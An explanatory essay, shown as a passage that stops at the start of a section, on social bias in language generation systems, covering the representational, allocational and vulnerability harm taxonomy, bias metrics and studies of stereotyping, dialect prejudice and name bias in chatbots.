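# Representational, allocational and vulnerability harms from biased language generation systems

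## Three kinds of harm from biased language generation

A language generation system is software that produces text, such as a chatbot, translator, summariser or writing assistant. Most now run on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of writing to predict which word is likely to come next. The system chooses a word, adds it to the text and predicts again until the reply is complete. People ask these systems about money, illness, schooling and work, and some people get worse or less respectful answers than others.

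*Societal Biases in Language Generation* (Sheng, Chang and colleagues, 2021) surveyed the research on this unevenness and sorted its consequences into three kinds. Representational harm concerns how a system portrays a group. Allocational harm concerns who gets jobs, care, schooling and other resources. Vulnerability harm makes a group easier to mislead, expose or manipulate. The first two categories were already familiar, but the survey added the third, which later schemes have mostly not adopted.

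### What the systems do, and what counts as bias

The survey divides the work of these systems into continuation and transformation tasks. In a continuation task, the system extends a text, as when autocomplete finishes a sentence or a chatbot replies to a message. In a transformation task, it turns one text into another, as in translation, summarising or rewriting. One language model can now do both, but the division still matters when looking for bias, because a translation can be checked against its original. If a system translates "nurse" in an English sentence about a man as the Spanish *enfermera* (a female nurse), the output is wrong, and a tester can count such errors.

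There is no correct way to continue a sentence such as "The woman was known for", an example from Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues' *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2024). Testers therefore compare the model's endings with those it writes after "The man was known for". They often score both sets with a proxy metric, a number that stands in for a harm they have not observed directly. One such metric is how positive the wording is.

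"Bias" here means a systematic and unjustified difference, given the task, in how a system treats or portrays social groups, rather than an error of estimation as in statistics. Some differences are justified. A summary of a massacre should name the people the killers targeted, and a slur that wounds one group may mean little when aimed at another. Blodgett (2021) makes both points in *Sociolinguistically Driven Approaches for Just Natural Language Processing* and warns that forcing identical outputs for every group can also cause harm.

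Not everyone defines bias this way. Gallegos and colleagues tie it to unequal treatment that grows out of historical and structural differences in power. Talat and Blodgett (2025), in *Ethics and Bias in Natural Language Processing*, call bias an essentially contested concept, with several meanings that sometimes conflict. This looseness has weakened research on the subject. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, read 146 papers on bias in language processing and found that their motives were often vague and inconsistent and that they seldom explained why the behaviour was wrong. Sorting harms into kinds is one remedy, because it requires researchers to specify who is harmed and what they lose.

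Bias can also affect the people a text describes, the people who write it or the people it addresses. Suppose that a city's housing office puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about rent benefit in English, Spanish and Somali. The chatbot may describe Somali claimants as likely cheats. It may misread questions written in Somali that it would understand in English. Or it may give a curter answer once a name has suggested that the reader is Somali. In a chat the writer and the reader are the same person, but misunderstanding her words is a different fault from adjusting the reply to who she seems to be. A demographic cue is a signal of who she is, such as a name, a dialect or a remark about herself. Sheng and colleagues found that most studies test for bias affecting the people described, because the cue and the evidence of bias then appear in the same text.

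### From two kinds of harm to three

The two older categories, allocative and representational harm, come from *The Problem With Bias*, a 2017 conference paper by Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach. According to *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019), allocative harm occurs when a system withholds opportunities or resources from certain people or groups. Representational harm, in Blodgett's restatement, occurs when a system represents some groups less favourably than others, demeans them, or fails to recognise that they exist.

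Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, presented the distinction to a much larger audience the same year, in her keynote at the machine-learning conference NIPS. The conference drew nearly 8,000 researchers to Long Beach, according to Wired's *Artificial Intelligence Seeks an Ethical Conscience*. Allocational harm happens at a moment of decision, such as when a bank refuses a mortgage, and the refusals can be counted. Representational harm works slowly through attitudes and beliefs, and it is diffuse, cultural and hard to put into a formula. Work on algorithmic fairness had started with allocation and mostly stayed there, and Crawford asked researchers to look at representation too.

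One of Crawford's examples involved both representational and allocational harm. Latanya Sweeney had shown in 2013 that a web search for a name common among Black Americans was more likely to bring up advertisements suggesting an arrest record. If an employer looks up an applicant, sees such an advertisement and moves on to the next candidate, the applicant loses a job because of the portrayal. But according to Gizmodo's report of the talk, Crawford said the association with crime also does harm outside hiring, whether or not anyone withholds a resource.

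Sheng and colleagues applied these two terms to text generation, using the word "impacts". A representational impact is an unfair representation of a group, through stereotypes, misrepresentation or denigration. Their examples include translation software that assigns a gender to an occupation. An allocational impact is an unequal allocation of resources across groups. They include any technology that works so badly for a group that it becomes a barrier to its members' opportunities in jobs, education or health.

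Their third term covers text that can "amplify a group's vulnerability to manipulation and harm". They name leaks of private information, misinformation and radicalising views. People who act on misinformation may confirm a stereotype about their group, and people whose personal data leaks may lose opportunities when someone misuses it. The survey found little evidence of how any of this affects people. Studies often cited representational harm as their motivation without measuring it, and researchers knew little about allocational harm because good text generators were still new.

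### A mistranslated greeting

The survey does include a real case of allocational harm, an arrest. In October 2017, a Palestinian construction worker posted a photograph of himself on Facebook, leaning against a bulldozer at Beitar Ilit, the Israeli settlement in the West Bank where he worked. The Arabic caption meant "good morning", but Facebook's automatic translation turned it into "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. Attackers had used bulldozers before, and police took the post for a threat, according to Euronews' *Erroneous translation of Palestinian man's Facebook post gets him arrested* (2017). They arrested the man, questioned him, and released him after a few hours. No Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest, according to a report in the newspaper Haaretz quoted in Language Log's *"Good morning" considered dangerous*. Police confirmed only that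 they had mistakenly arrested a man and then released him, according to Arab News' *'Good morning' Facebook post leads to arrest of Palestinian*, so the other details depend on Haaretz's report.

The case is a weaker example of bias than it looks, because a single bad translation can happen to anyone. Showing bias would require evidence that the software mistranslated Arabic more often, or more dangerously, than other languages. Privacy International's *Facebook auto-translation AI error results in Palestinian man's arrest* gives a reason to suspect this, since Arabic's many dialects make it hard to translate by machine, but that alone doesn't show that it happened. The word "allocation" also fits loosely, because the man lost some hours of liberty, and the police, not the software, detained him.

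The case is a much better illustration of the difference between a system's behaviour, meaning what it outputs, and its impact, meaning what then happens to people. Here the system output two wrong words. If the officers had asked a colleague to read the Arabic, which would have taken four seconds, the same output would have had no impact. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022) builds this distinction into its definition of harms as the "adverse lived experiences" that follow when a system operates in the world, so a biased sentence that nobody reads does not count as a harm.

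Nearly all tests measure a model's behaviour. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) notes that researchers rarely benchmark the real disparities that generated text causes. Tests of how well a model performs for each group are easier to build, and differences in performance may well lead to harm later, but this needs checking. Talat and Blodgett report that bias in a model's internal representations often does not correlate with bias in the finished application. If one measure of the software predicts another so poorly, neither can be relied on to predict harm to people such as tenants or patients.

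### One chatbot, three harms

Suppose a caseworker asks the housing chatbot to draft a training leaflet with sample cases of benefit fraud, and in draft after draft the fraudsters have Somali names. This is the chatbot's behaviour, and anyone can check it by generating a few hundred drafts and counting the names. The drafts don't show the impact on people. A Somali claimant reads the leaflet in the waiting room and feels accused, and caseworkers who have used it for a year start to look harder at Somali files. Blodgett separates these two kinds of impact, the discomfort of one user and the slow change in how a whole society sees a group. *Bias and Fairness in Chatbots* (2023) adds that the second effect reaches further as the number of users grows.

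A tenant asks in English whether she can still claim rent support for the past three months. The chatbot explains that the office will backdate a claim if she gives a good reason. Her neighbour asks the same question in Somali, and the reply doesn't mention backdating. The impact of this omission is that the neighbour never applies for three months of rent support. If a friend tells her about backdating, the allocational harm disappears, though the chatbot is as faulty as before. The office could in principle measure this harm by comparing how many Somali-speaking and English-speaking tenants receive backdated payments, provided it records their language and accounts for who was eligible.

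Now suppose the Somali version wrongly states that tenants must apply through a paid agent. Somali speakers are then more likely than their English-speaking neighbours to believe a stranger who offers to file their claim for a fee and asks for their bank details, even though the sentence insults nobody and the office has turned nobody away. The false sentence is the behaviour, and this greater exposure to fraud is its first impact. If the stranger empties a tenant's account, she loses money she needed for rent. If he files invented claims in his clients' names and a local paper runs a story on Somali benefit fraud, the group's reputation suffers even though its members were the victims.

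### Is vulnerability a harm or a route to harm?

The last example shows why the third category is open to objection. Sheng and colleagues call vulnerability "an intermediate impact", one that makes a group more susceptible to representational and allocational harms. If it is only that, vulnerability is a step towards the other two kinds of harm rather than a third kind. The tenant who trusted the false agent lost money, which is an allocational harm, and listing her case under vulnerability as well counts the same loss twice.

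But coming earlier in the chain doesn't disqualify vulnerability as a kind of harm, because representational harm often comes earlier too. Crawford put representation at the root of allocative harm, according to Packt's notes on her keynote. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* also places it upstream in many cases, but adds that it can be damaging in its own right. For example, a demeaning answer wrongs the claimant who reads it even when her money arrives on time. Whether vulnerability passes the same test depends on whether a raised risk wrongs someone even when nothing comes of it.

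A false statement that nobody acts on has probably harmed nobody. Leaking personal data is more likely to be harmful in itself, and Shelby and colleagues count an unwanted flow of private information as a harm even if nobody misuses it. They also count the loss of control over one's own choices as a harm, which would cover a person whom a chatbot has manipulated into a decision, even one that turns out well.

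Sheng and colleagues make a more modest defence, writing that naming vulnerability separately could help people recognise the other harms. An auditor who checks the housing chatbot only for insults and wrongful refusals will pass the sentence about paid agents, because it is polite and isn't a refusal. The damage becomes visible only after the rent money is gone. With a separate category for text that leaves people vulnerable to harm, the auditor has a reason to examine that sentence.

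Some results of misleading text are neither representational nor allocational, which also supports having a vulnerability category, though the survey's wording obscures this. Blodgett places text that misleads, radicalises or encourages self-harm outside representational harm, and a person who injures herself on a chatbot's advice has not, in any ordinary sense, missed out on a resource. A wider definition, on which vulnerability means being more open to manipulation or injury, would cover her case. So the objection succeeds against the survey's definition and many of its cases, but the category is still worth keeping as a way of catching trouble early. Using it requires comparing how groups fare, because false text that misleads everyone equally is faulty but not biased, and a count of false answers alone cannot show the difference.

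### Other ways of dividing the harms

Most other schemes keep representational and allocational harms but disagree about what to add to them. The usual addition is quality-of-service harm, which occurs when a system works worse for some people than for others. Shelby and colleagues cite speech recognition that got 35 per cent of words wrong for Black speakers and 19 per cent for white speakers. Someone who has to repeat herself or change her accent loses time and may get frustrated, though nobody has insulted her or refused her a job. A separate category makes this extra work visible, whereas Sheng and colleagues can include it only by treating poor performance as a barrier to something else.

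*Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation* (2023) treats the language model itself as a resource, so a model that understands one variety of English less well causes allocational harm because that resource is unfairly shared. Gallegos and colleagues, like Blodgett, classify the same problem as representational harm, while *Characteristics of Harmful Text* puts it in a separate category, "capability fairness". Different works would therefore classify a chatbot's misreading of Somali differently, and their totals for "representational harm" may not be comparable.

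| Scheme | Worse performance for a group | Leaked personal data | False information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheng and colleagues | Allocational | Vulnerability | Vulnerability |
| Blodgett | Representational | No class | No class |
| Shelby and colleagues | Quality of service | Interpersonal | Societal |
| Gallegos and colleagues | Representational | No class | No class |

Blodgett also lists public participation, which does not clearly fit any of the three kinds of harm. If a moderation filter mistakes African American Language for abuse and removes it, its speakers lose part of their voice in public debate. She also cites a Facebook error that briefly stopped people from posting in Jinghpaw, a language of the Kachin minority in Myanmar. People who cannot speak in public also cannot easily complain there about the loss, and stretching "resource" to include a public voice would hide this particular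 feature of the harm.

Shelby and colleagues offer the broadest classification, with five classes of harm drawn from 172 articles and frameworks. Besides representational, allocative and quality-of-service harms, they include interpersonal harms, such as stalking and invasion of privacy, and societal harms, such as misinformation, environmental damage and wrongful arrest. The case of the man with the bulldozer belongs in the societal class, under political and civic harm, where it fits better than under allocation. Before they merged overlapping themes, 134 of their 169 codes were in the interpersonal and societal classes. These figures count the different harms researchers have described, not how often they occur, but they suggest that the original pair of representational and allocative harms leaves out a lot. A drawback of the broader scheme is that it puts leaked data and false information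 in separate classes, which makes it easier to overlook whether both affect the same group.

Gallegos and colleagues instead use only two main classes, with subdivisions. They split allocational harm into direct discrimination, which depends explicitly on group membership, and indirect discrimination, which works through a proxy for it. The three-way scheme does not make this distinction, which matters when fixing a system because deleting the word "Somali" from a housing file does little if the postcode carries the same information. Talat and Blodgett add experiential harm, the effect on a user's state of mind. They cite an experiment with voice assistants that made more errors for Black users, in which Black participants showed more self-consciousness and lower self-esteem than white participants. *LLM Harms* (Chen, Atkinson and colleagues, 2025) sorts harms by stage of development and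 use, so it includes harm to the workers who label training data.

*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also lists three kinds of harm, but they are representational, allocational and quality-of-service harms. Readers of recent work may therefore need to check which three a writer means by "three kinds of harm".

### Where bias gets in

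Bias can enter a language model at several stages, and fixing one stage can leave bias from another in place. Developers train language models largely on text from the web, which carries the prejudices of the people who wrote it. Filtering that text with lists of offensive words can make the bias worse, because it also removes writing by groups who have reclaimed those words or need them to describe their lives. In post-training, when developers tune a model to follow instructions and norms, paid annotators rank its answers. As Ziems and colleagues point out, this trains the model to match the preferences of those annotators and the people who instruct them.

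The next stage is choosing the output words. The model assigns probabilities to possible words, and a separate rule uses them to make the choice. Sheng and colleagues found that changing this rule alters the measured bias. The last stage is deployment. An office may use a model for work its makers did not intend, with or without a caseworker to check the replies. People whom the system serves badly tend to stop using it, so developers get less feedback from them.

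## Stereotyping, demeaning and erasure in generated text

Most definitions of representational harm name three behaviours, stereotyping, demeaning and erasure, without explaining how to recognise them. As a result, two people counting these behaviours in the same thousand outputs will disagree. Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, offer sharper definitions based on a theory in the philosophy of language that treats speaking as a way of acting. Someone at dinner who asks "Can you pass the salt?" utters some words, makes a request by uttering them, and usually gets the salt. Stereotyping, demeaning and erasure are behaviours, like making the request, and harm is an impact, like getting the salt.

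### What each behaviour does

A stereotyping statement presents the members of a group as alike and as different from other people, and it treats the trait they share as a sign of true membership. Suppose the housing chatbot writes that Somali families always look after their own. Although the sentence is friendly, it makes a Somali tenant whose relatives have turned him away look like an exception, perhaps not quite a proper Somali, and a caseworker may assume he has somewhere to sleep.

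Corvi and colleagues count flattering and neutral generalisations as stereotypes, along with hostile ones. Their examples include benevolent sexism and the "model minority" myth about Asian Americans. An auditor who searches only for negative wording will miss both.

Like a stereotype, a demeaning statement sets a group apart, but it does so in a way that lowers the group and makes no claim about what a true member is like. A mild example is "Somali tenants need everything explained twice," which treats adults as children. Erasure removes differences that matter to the people concerned, as when a chatbot tells a caseworker that Somalis and Ethiopians are basically the same. A chatbot also commits erasure when it denies that a group exists or plays down what its members have suffered.

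Stereotyping and demeaning are harder to tell apart than their definitions suggest. Corvi and colleagues list praise for a group's bravery in adversity as demeaning, because it reduces people to one trait, but they list other praise as stereotyping. Two careful annotators could easily disagree about which category "Somali mothers are so strong" belongs in.

They also take the debatable position that a text of this kind entrenches an unjust social hierarchy at the moment the system generates it. On that view, a count of bad outputs is nearly a count of harms. Under Shelby and colleagues' definition of harm, it is only a count of outputs that could lead to harm. The three definitions are useful on either view because they describe the system's behaviour, and separate experiments can test the effect on readers.

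Corvi and colleagues wrote their definitions for single statements and acknowledge that the definitions would need some adaptation to cover patterns across many outputs. Much of the evidence concerns such patterns. For example, a thousand stories may repeatedly cast the same group of people as needing help, even if no single sentence is objectionable.

### Sentiment and regard

Researchers usually score outputs by machine because nobody can read half a million of them. The easiest score is sentiment, which is how positive or negative the overall wording is. Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter* that sentiment can miss how a text makes a group look, which they called regard. "XYZ was a pimp and her friend was happy", where XYZ stands for any group, has positive sentiment but negative regard for XYZ. "XYZ, known for his kindness, had died alone"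 has negative sentiment but positive regard.

To find out how often the difference between sentiment and regard matters, the researchers had three people label each of 360 sentences for both, and kept the 302 with a clear majority label. For prompts about respect, such as "XYZ was known for", sentiment and regard agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.95 (1 would be perfect agreement). For prompts about work, such as "XYZ worked as", the correlation fell to 0.70, because a sentence can describe a job in neutral words and still convey low regard if people look down on that job. When an automatic sentiment tool replaced the human sentiment labels, the correlation with regard on the work prompts dropped to 0.54.

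They then trained a classifier to label regard automatically. It correctly labelled a little under 80 per cent of a test set of only 30 sentences. Regard scores are therefore rough, and better for comparing large amounts of text than for judging a single sentence.

In their later survey, Sheng and colleagues used this program on the language model GPT-2. They generated 1,000 endings per group for prompts such as "The gay person was known for" and "The straight person was known for". They also varied the rule for picking each word. Top-k sampling draws from a fixed number of the most likely next words, here 40. Nucleus sampling draws from the smallest set of most likely words whose probabilities add up to a set total, here 95 per cent, so it picks unlikely words more often.

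| Rule | Group in prompt | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Positive minus negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | Gay | 53% | 32% | 15% | −38 |
| Top-k | Straight | 18% | 49% | 33% | +15 |
| Nucleus | Gay | 53% | 35% | 11% | −42 |
| Nucleus | Straight | 31% | 50% | 20% | −11 |

The gap between the two groups is 53 points under top-k sampling and 31 points under nucleus sampling. It is smaller under nucleus sampling because the endings about straight people are much worse, while those about gay people are slightly worse. Reporting only the gap would make this look like a reduction in bias, so each group's share needs to appear next to it.

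### When dull text scores as fair

The same experiment revealed a second problem with scores. Sheng and colleagues compared the two sampling rules with two search rules, which look for the most probable text and so produce safe, repetitive sentences. Greedy search picks the most likely word at each step. Beam search builds several candidate sentences and picks the most probable one. They tested all four on GPT, GPT-2 and XLNet, early language models that are very small by present standards.

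Search and sampling decoding methods gave similar results when the shares of text with each sentiment were compared between two groups. They differed on absolute metrics, which give a single score where zero means no bias. One of these, individual fairness, measures how far apart the sentiment scores of a model's continuations are when the prompts differ only in the group, country or occupation they mention. XLNet scored 0.08 with beam search and 0.30 with nucleus sampling, while GPT-2 scored 0.19 and 0.36.

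With beam search, XLNet used 217 different words across the test, against 2,991 with nucleus sampling, and wrote endings like "Raven is known for her work". Its output was less varied, but the model was no less biased. A model that ended every sentence this way would score zero for bias but be useless. Sheng and colleagues concluded that diversity can confound these metrics, since none of them accounts for it. Their experiment cannot separate the effect of diversity from that of the decoding method, because both changed together.

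Generated text can also be less varied when it describes some groups than when it describes others. *The Effect of Group Status on the Variability of Group Representations* (2024) found that ChatGPT's texts about African, Asian and Hispanic Americans were more alike than its texts about White Americans. Corvi and colleagues' definition of stereotyping includes presenting the members of a group as alike. Evaluations should therefore measure variety in its own right, and do so for each group.

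### Half a million short stories

Naming a group in a prompt can make a model more cautious, so Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024) used prompts that named no group in *Laissez-Faire Harms*. They asked five 2023 chatbots (ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2) for stories of up to 100 words about American life at school, at work and between friends, siblings or lovers. Each model answered each of 100 prompts 1,000 times. Half of the prompts were neutral, and the other half made one character depend on another, such as a struggling student mentored by a star classmate. The researchers estimated the characters' race from their first names, using Florida voter records in which 27 million people had stated their race.

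The researchers measured omission, which is close to what Corvi and colleagues call erasure, by dividing a group's share of the characters in neutral stories by its share of the US population. Between 71 and 84 per cent of characters were White, depending on the model and the setting. Every other racial group was underrepresented, with typical ratios between 0.22 and 0.66. Characters with non-binary pronouns made up less than 0.5 per cent in every model except ChatGPT 3.5.

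When the story needed someone to be in difficulty, the missing names turned up. These are the counts for the classroom stories, all five models together:

| Name | Neutral story | Star student | Struggling student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah | 11,699 | 10,925 | 5,939 |
| John | 5,915 | 5,239 | 3,005 |
| Maria | 550 | 364 | 13,580 |
| Juan | 8 | 12 | 2,213 |
| Jamal | 9 | 40 | 211 |

A struggling character named Maria appears in nearly one in five of the 75,000 mentoring stories. In one, written by Claude 2.0, Maria has just moved from Mexico and is having trouble in Spanish class, even though Spanish is her own language, and John tutors her.

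Shieh and colleagues also report subordination ratios, which divide a group's share of the dependent role by its share of the dominant one. The ratio for Latino male students in Claude 2.0's stories is 1,308.6. The raw counts are better evidence, because the ratio becomes very large when a group almost never appears in the dominant role. In a 2025 summary of the work, Shieh and colleagues note that Claude cast Juan as the struggling student 1,380 times and as the star once. Two or three more stories with Juan as the star would have cut the ratio for his name by more than half.

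The wording of the prompts may have contributed too. In the published examples, "American" describes the star student, doctor or software developer, while the person who needs help has no stated nationality. This difference could lead a model to make the second character foreign, which would explain some of the characters named Maria who have just arrived from Mexico. It would not explain why Jamal, a name common among Black Americans, goes to the struggling character five times as often as to the successful one.

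### Dialect

A model can infer as much from a writer's dialect as from a name, and developers may be less likely to test for the effects of dialect. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) presented tweets to 12 versions of five language models, the newest being GPT-4, and measured which words each model predicted would follow a phrase like "a person who says this tends to be". The tweets were in either African American English or standard American English, and the prompts never mentioned race. In the stricter version of the test, the tweets came in pairs with the same meaning, such as one beginning "I be so happy when I wake up" and one beginning "I am so happy when I wake up".

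When asked openly about African Americans, GPT-4 associated them with the adjectives "passionate", "intelligent" and "ambitious", but it associated writers of African American English with "suspicious", "aggressive" and "loud". Hofmann and colleagues compared the models' adjectives with those Americans had chosen in a series of surveys since 1933. The stereotypes from open questions were closest to the 2012 survey, while those elicited by dialect were closest to the 1933 one. The researchers also tested Appalachian English and deliberately garbled text, and found that a general bias against dialects or bad spelling could not explain the result.

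The preprint *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) describes imaginary trials in which a tweet was the only evidence. The models convicted 68.7 per cent of defendants who wrote in African American English and 62.1 per cent of those who wrote in standard English. For defendants already guilty of murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7 and 22.8 per cent of cases respectively. No court works like this, and the figures are weak evidence of what would happen in one, but they show that the models' associations with dialect are strong enough to change their decisions. The models also suggested jobs such as cook and guard more often, and professor and economist less often, for writers of African American English.

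Most worryingly, the usual remedies did not clearly reduce hidden prejudice. Larger models understood the dialect better and showed less open prejudice, but their hidden prejudice was stronger. Post-training with human feedback also improved open attitudes much more than hidden ones. On a scale from −2 to 2, the adjectives for African Americans rose from −0.22 in GPT-3, which had no such training, to 1.05 in GPT-3.5, which did. The adjectives for speakers of the dialect rose only from −1.15 to −1.03, a change that could easily be due to chance. This compares only one pair of models, which may have differed in other ways, so it is weak evidence for a general claim about human feedback. But it shows that a developer can reduce open stereotypes while leaving hidden ones about the same.

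### The user's name in real chats

*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a study by OpenAI, used real requests instead of stories and imaginary trials invented by researchers. The team took 1.1 million English prompts from paying ChatGPT users, sorted the common ones into 66 tasks, and had six of the company's models answer the opening message as if the user had a different first name. ChatGPT can remember names between conversations, and at the time it had access to a name in about 15 per cent of a user's chats.

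A chatbot's answers vary even when nothing about the user changes, so Eloundou and colleagues needed a way to subtract this noise. In one of their examples, a user asks for "ECE" projects, which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Suppose the chatbot picks each meaning half the time for every user. In a quarter of random pairs of answers to two users, Mary and John, Mary will get teaching projects and John engineering ones, which looks like a stereotype. In another quarter, the reverse will happen. The researchers subtract the second rate from the first, which gives zero here.

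The researchers used another language model to classify whether each pair of answers showed a harmful stereotype. At first they told the model which group had received each answer, and it classified almost any difference as a harmful stereotype, often doing so again for the same pair after they swapped the group labels. They solved this by hiding the groups and having the model guess which answer went to which group. Its ratings then matched human ratings well for gender but less well for race, so the results for race are weaker evidence.

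The net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1 per cent across random prompts. It was highest in open-ended tasks. When users asked for a story, the rate exceeded 2 per cent for GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model, while the rates for the other models stayed below 1 per cent on every task. Ratings for race were generally lower. The researchers found no significant difference in the quality of answers by gender or race.

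The two studies measured different things, so these numbers can be consistent with half a million stories in which characters named Maria often struggle. Eloundou and colleagues looked for changes in responses that depend on who is asking. If Mary and John both ask for a classroom story and both get one in which John rescues Maria, the net rate is zero. A chatbot can therefore treat its users equally and still stereotype the people it writes about. The study also covers only what a first name reveals in the first message. A user's dialect or choice of topics could still change the answer.

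Eloundou and colleagues report more encouraging results on post-training than Hofmann and colleagues. Across four models and several tasks, finished models showed roughly 3 to 12 times less name bias than the same models before reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a model learns from ratings of its answers. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern after giving 77 models sentence openings such as "We are". Nearly all the models without post-training praised their own group and disparaged outsiders, but only some of the post-trained ones did. A name is an unstated cue, as dialect is, so post-training evidently can reduce more than open prejudice, though it may only work on cues that developers thought of.

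### Models of 2026

By 2026 the leading models were answering almost every question correctly on BBQ, the best-known stereotype test. BBQ asks questions about short scenes. One scene involves an Asian man, a Black man and drugs, and the question is which of the men uses drugs. In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) report that Claude Opus gets 99.7 per cent of the test right. But recognising a stereotype in a test is a different skill from avoiding one while writing, so they asked 23 recent models for stories in ten languages.

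Each prompt fixed one fact about the main character, such as an age, a religion or a job, and a situation, such as going to a job interview. The model made up everything else. This produced about 650,000 stories, from which other language models extracted 19 attributes of each character, including age, income and education. The researchers looked for pairs of traits that appeared together unusually often, using a measure called lift. If 8 per cent of all characters work in finance and 20 per cent of Jewish characters do, the lift is 20 divided by 8, or 2.5. They kept pairs with a lift of at least 2 that chance could not explain, and asked 247 people in Britain to rate whether each pair reinforced a harmful stereotype.

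All 23 models produced harmful associations, from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash, along with about 200 harmless ones, such as old people being retired. Every model gave non-binary characters jobs in the arts, and 12 gave Jewish characters jobs in finance. Bigger models did no better than small ones, and models that users rank higher did, if anything, slightly worse. OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Mistral's models tended to do a little better than Google's and Alibaba's, though the gap was too small to be sure of.

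Harmful associations varied a good deal with the language of the prompt. About half of a model's harmful associations appeared in at most two of the ten languages. In English, the models portrayed Latin American immigrants as poorly educated. The models linked rural life with illiteracy almost only in languages associated with developing countries. Testing in English alone would miss many of these associations. The ratings have a similar weakness, because people in Britain decided what counts as harmful in a Hindi or an Arabic story.

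One cheap remedy helped. Telling the models to avoid stereotypes reduced harmful associations, while asking them for diverse and inclusive characters did not.

Developers also publish their own results in system cards, documents that describe how they tested a new model. In its June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the two models perform similarly to their predecessors on prompts about bias and rarely refuse harmless requests in this area. Anthropic makes the same comparison for Claude Sonnet 5. These comparisons with earlier models don't show how biased the new ones are. Anthropic's earlier models were among those that produced harmful associations in *StereoTales*, so the newer ones probably do too, but this inference is tentative because the two tests differ.

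Open stereotyping has fallen so far that the standard quiz hardly separates the leading models. But hidden stereotypes, which show up only across thousands of stories, remain in every model that Le Jeune and colleagues tested, and more capable models have no fewer of them. It is harder to say how much dialect prejudice remains, because the newest model Hofmann and colleagues tested dates from 2023, and their numbers should not be used to describe current models.

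### Are some of the differences accurate, or wanted?

Only an unjustified difference counts as bias, so one objection is that some of these differences are justified. For example, a doctor's assistant should not offer a woman a prostate check. Researchers call the ability to treat groups differently when the situation calls for it difference awareness, and a test that marks every difference as bias will give a model with this ability a worse score. The objection can be about accuracy or about what people want.

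Some of these findings show more clearly than others that the generated text is inaccurate. Shieh and colleagues compared their neutral stories with the census and found that the models included minorities far less often than their share of the population would predict. They offer no such baseline for the struggling students, but it is hard to imagine a school system in which 37 students named Maria struggle for every one who excels, while students named Sarah usually do well. *StereoTales* provides weaker evidence of inaccuracy. Lift compares stories with other stories, so a high value doesn't show that an association is false. For example, the raters found it harmful to associate administrative jobs with women, but women do hold most secretarial jobs in many countries.

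That example also shows the limit of the defence. Le Jeune and colleagues rightly asked their raters separately whether each pattern is common in real life and whether it reinforces a harmful stereotype. A story has one main character, and the labour market doesn't require her to be a secretary. If most stories with a secretary make the same choice, they present a statistical tendency as a rule.

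Eloundou and colleagues found one plausible case of a difference that users might want. When asked for restaurants, the chatbot might recommend an Asian restaurant to someone with an Asian-sounding name, and some users would like that. But the researchers also note that a name is an unreliable guide to who someone is, and a person who wants Korean food can ask for it. Difference awareness is much easier to defend when the user has stated her identity and it bears on the request. For example, a tenant who writes that she is Somali and asks for a local support group should hear about Somali ones.

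Before scoring a model, testers can ask people who know the subject how often answers should differ with a person's identity. For *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care*, graders looked at answers to pairs of questions that differed in the patient's identity, and judged that 91 per cent of the answers should not differ. This result covers a single field of medicine, and the graders could be wrong, but it suggests that answers should differ in a minority of cases. A good test should mark those cases in advance and penalise a model that gives the same answer in them.

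Corvi and colleagues define erasure more broadly than most, and include calls to treat everyone identically, such as a statement that a group shouldn't get special treatment. This fits their definition because such a statement can dismiss the group's different needs. But it is also an ordinary political opinion, and a developer who trained a chatbot never to express it would be taking a side. A better metric won't settle this disagreement, because it is about what is fair.

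### Why evaluators build their own tests

*Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (Harvey, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people who evaluate chatbots for a living mostly don't use the many published tests. In the summer of 2024, the researchers interviewed 12 people who evaluate systems built on language models, most of them at technology companies. No published tool was used by more than one or two of the 12, and five said they could not use any.

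The interviewees complained mainly that the tools don't measure what they are supposed to. One found that many examples in a dataset meant to reveal gender bias in hate speech detection software contained words for men and women but had nothing to do with gender bias. Others kept finding mislabelled examples. Half of the 12 interviewees were uneasy about any public test, because a model may have seen the questions in training, in which case a high score proves little. The near-perfect results on BBQ may have the same problem.

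The tools also fitted the teams' products badly. A list of American racial stereotypes does little to help someone testing a workplace assistant. Even a sound test yields a number with no obvious meaning, and one interviewee asked, "when will this number become problematic?" Some teams gave low priority to harms they had no way to fix, since measuring them would take time and change nothing. Others ran into rules on security and data licences, or had no time to look for existing tools, so they wrote their own.

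Twelve practitioners are too few to show how common these problems are, and the group probably leans towards people with complaints. Harvey and colleagues cold-emailed 73 other practitioners and got one interview. Many of those who declined cited confidentiality agreements. Companies also keep much of what they measure with their in-house tests secret, so outsiders who want to know how a product portrays people often have only the published tools that the product's own evaluators have set aside.

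## Whether stereotyped text changes the people who read it

Even a test that satisfied every practitioner whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed would only count what a system writes. Most accounts of representational harm concern what readers come to believe about a group, how its members see themselves, and how much standing the group has in society. These things change over years, and family, school, television and the news shape them too. The number of stereotypes counted in a chatbot's output could double with little added harm if hardly anyone read or believed the extra ones, and harm could grow without any rise in that number if more people started using the chatbot.

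### From output to conduct

Several steps separate a stereotyped sentence from harm to a person, and each needs its own evidence. Counting the Somali names among the invented fraudsters in the housing office's training leaflet provides evidence only for the first step, the output.

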